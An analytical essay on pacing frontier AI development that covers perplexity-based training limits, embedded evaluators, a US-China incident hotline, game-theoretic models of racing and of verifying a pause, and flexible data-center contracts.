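In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central idea that developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements,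 until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at log-perplexities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

Such a limit restricts the size of a step, so that a developer cannot jump far beyond the level it knows how to monitor. It works only if people can measure progress in time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one. At the new pace, an outsider whose information was nine weeks old could miss the whole crossing. The acceleration is not certain. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that it is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI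 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a loss (log-perplexity) of 0.75 each, and another splits it into 130 tokens with a loss of 0.60 each. The second model has a lower, and so better, loss per token, but its total loss is higher, at 78 against 75. Companies could fix this by all reporting loss per character on the same test text.

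A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models practice tasks and receive rewards for succeeding. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned about relying on this one. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, companies held at a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. The resulting progress might arrive in one large step when the limit rose, and new data centers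 opened in the meantime would make that step larger.

Limits on training compute might miss even more. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies are getting more from each unit of compute, and perplexity reflects that improvement at least partly.

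The exchange shortened the information lag, whatever happens to the limits. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve 12 days after Pachocki's article. It included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, so outsiders learned roughly how good the November model was within five weeks. Pachocki accepted that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But a loss curve shows how good a model is, not how to build it, so it helps a follower much less than published methods would.

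### Embedded evaluators and the incident channel

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts with almost the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone and has begun working with such evaluators.

Embedded evaluators would shorten the information lag. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a permanent team could notice a change of pace much sooner. Rivals would benefit only if the evaluators could report this to them or to someone who would act on it. A trusted statement that A was keeping to an agreed pace might also let B drop its safety margin.

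Evaluators do not make speed less profitable, however. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord will not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. In Richardson's model, audits can shorten a delay without changing the reaction strength, k.

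The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises in his second essay. The hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents sooner, and might keep it from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Neither government would learn how capable the other's models are, so the hotline will probably have little effect on the race unless regular contact reduces the margins that each side adds out of mistrust.

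### When only some developers slow down

In Richardson's model, restraint spreads in the same way as effort. If only A becomes less ambitious in the worked case, B's effort falls by 0.6 units for every unit that A's falls. In Gan's model of competing companies, rivals also slow down only partly when one company holds back. In its main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch that to 69 months, while a pledge by one company would add much less time.

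Unexpectedly, the same model implies that if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. This would affect k directly by removing the reward for winning. Gan notes that real disclosure falls short of this because companies publish late, keep some research private and can't keep published findings from foreign rivals.

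A foreign rival that ignores the rules could make a waiting period harmful. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a leader and a follower six months behind, using an illustrative 75% risk of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. A rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models cuts the risk from the leader's own AI to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the total risk from 80% to 87%. A wait is attractive as a brake because it slows faster growth more. Here, that means it holds the leader back mostly near the end, when progress is fastest, so the follower draws level while both have very dangerous systems.

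A rule that slows the leader throughout does better in this simulation, with total risk falling to 41% if the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety from the start. These results depend on a follower that never slows down and learns about safety at half the leader's pace. Gan's simulated lag also differs from the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, so the simulation is a reason to be careful about timing, but it doesn't predict what that law would do.

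Lifland objects that domestic measures can't gain enough time even if they work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including chip controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example, because it encourages others to race as well.

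Gan's simulation gives a rough estimate of how long such controls might delay the follower. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends this to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's ideas extends it to 14.9. Better security, which slows the absorption of ideas, therefore adds more delay than slower capacity growth, but each adds less than three months.

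The two camps agree more about the next step than about the final goal. AI Futures Project accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

### How long an agreement stays verifiable

An international pause raises a different timing problem. Suppose the leader and follower in Gan's simulation both stop capability research, and the follower later resumes in secret. The response window is the time the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

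The window shrinks during the pause even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep adding compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7 months.

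Let inspections produce findings at an average rate of m per month, and let the window be w months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that nobody answers 3.2, and an open race 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0 + 2.2·e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. As w falls, m has to rise. Inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.056. Together the two conditions require a window of at least 6.9 months. The pause crosses that limit after 18.9 months.

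Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Each month the leader needs to restart its program after a finding shortens the agreement by about four months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement can last 25.5 months. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader but models six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original inspection cost.

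The dates are much less reliable than the direction. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and replacing them with the simulation's own risks makes the agreement workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Inspections strong enough to make cheating unprofitable would still miss 68% of attempts. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. If the winner is instead whoever first reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, the leader still wins after a scheduled restart in month 36.

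Compute may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold annual growth for recent chip sales. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and a follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start, the limit rises from 18.9 months to roughly 27.

The build lag affects how quickly countries could stop compute from growing. If they halted only new data-center projects, sites already under construction would keep adding compute for about two years. Growth could end much sooner if they also stopped chip purchases, because companies often order chips only months before a site opens. A pause agreement that covered chip deliveries as well as training would therefore stay verifiable for longer.

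### Making compute orders easier to change

Waits, limits and evaluators barely change the 104 weeks that construction takes in the compute loop. Companies can reduce the effect of that delay by committing less of their money at the start.

If a company starts its buildings two years ahead but orders chips, which are about two-thirds of the cost, only six months ahead, it commits the average dollar about 51 weeks ahead instead of 104. That shortens the lag by 53 weeks, about six times as much as immediate disclosure of rivals' models would.

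Shorter contracts let a developer restrain itself sooner, but the data center's owner will charge for taking on the risk. Suppose an owner would accept a rent of 100 a year for a fixed five-year contract. If the tenant may instead leave after the first year, the owner might see a 30% chance that it will do so and that the site will then earn only 50 a year. The owner would need a rent of about 116 to expect the same income. A developer that is unsure of its growth might find the option to leave worth paying 16% more rent.

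Resale can't remove a surplus that every company shares, but an active rental market can expose it early. Other companies learned of the November 2026 fall in rents within weeks, long before they could have learned of a surplus by watching new buildings open. Low rents may also lead a racing company to rent more, so flexible contracts curb overbuilding more reliably than they curb the race.

Flexible contracts could also make pacing cheaper. Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers minimum payments even if its research chips sit idle. Those chips stay busy with other work during a 14-day wait, but might not during a long pause in capability research. If contracts suspended the minimum payments during a legally required pause, developers would have less reason to oppose one, although their suppliers would have more reason to oppose it.
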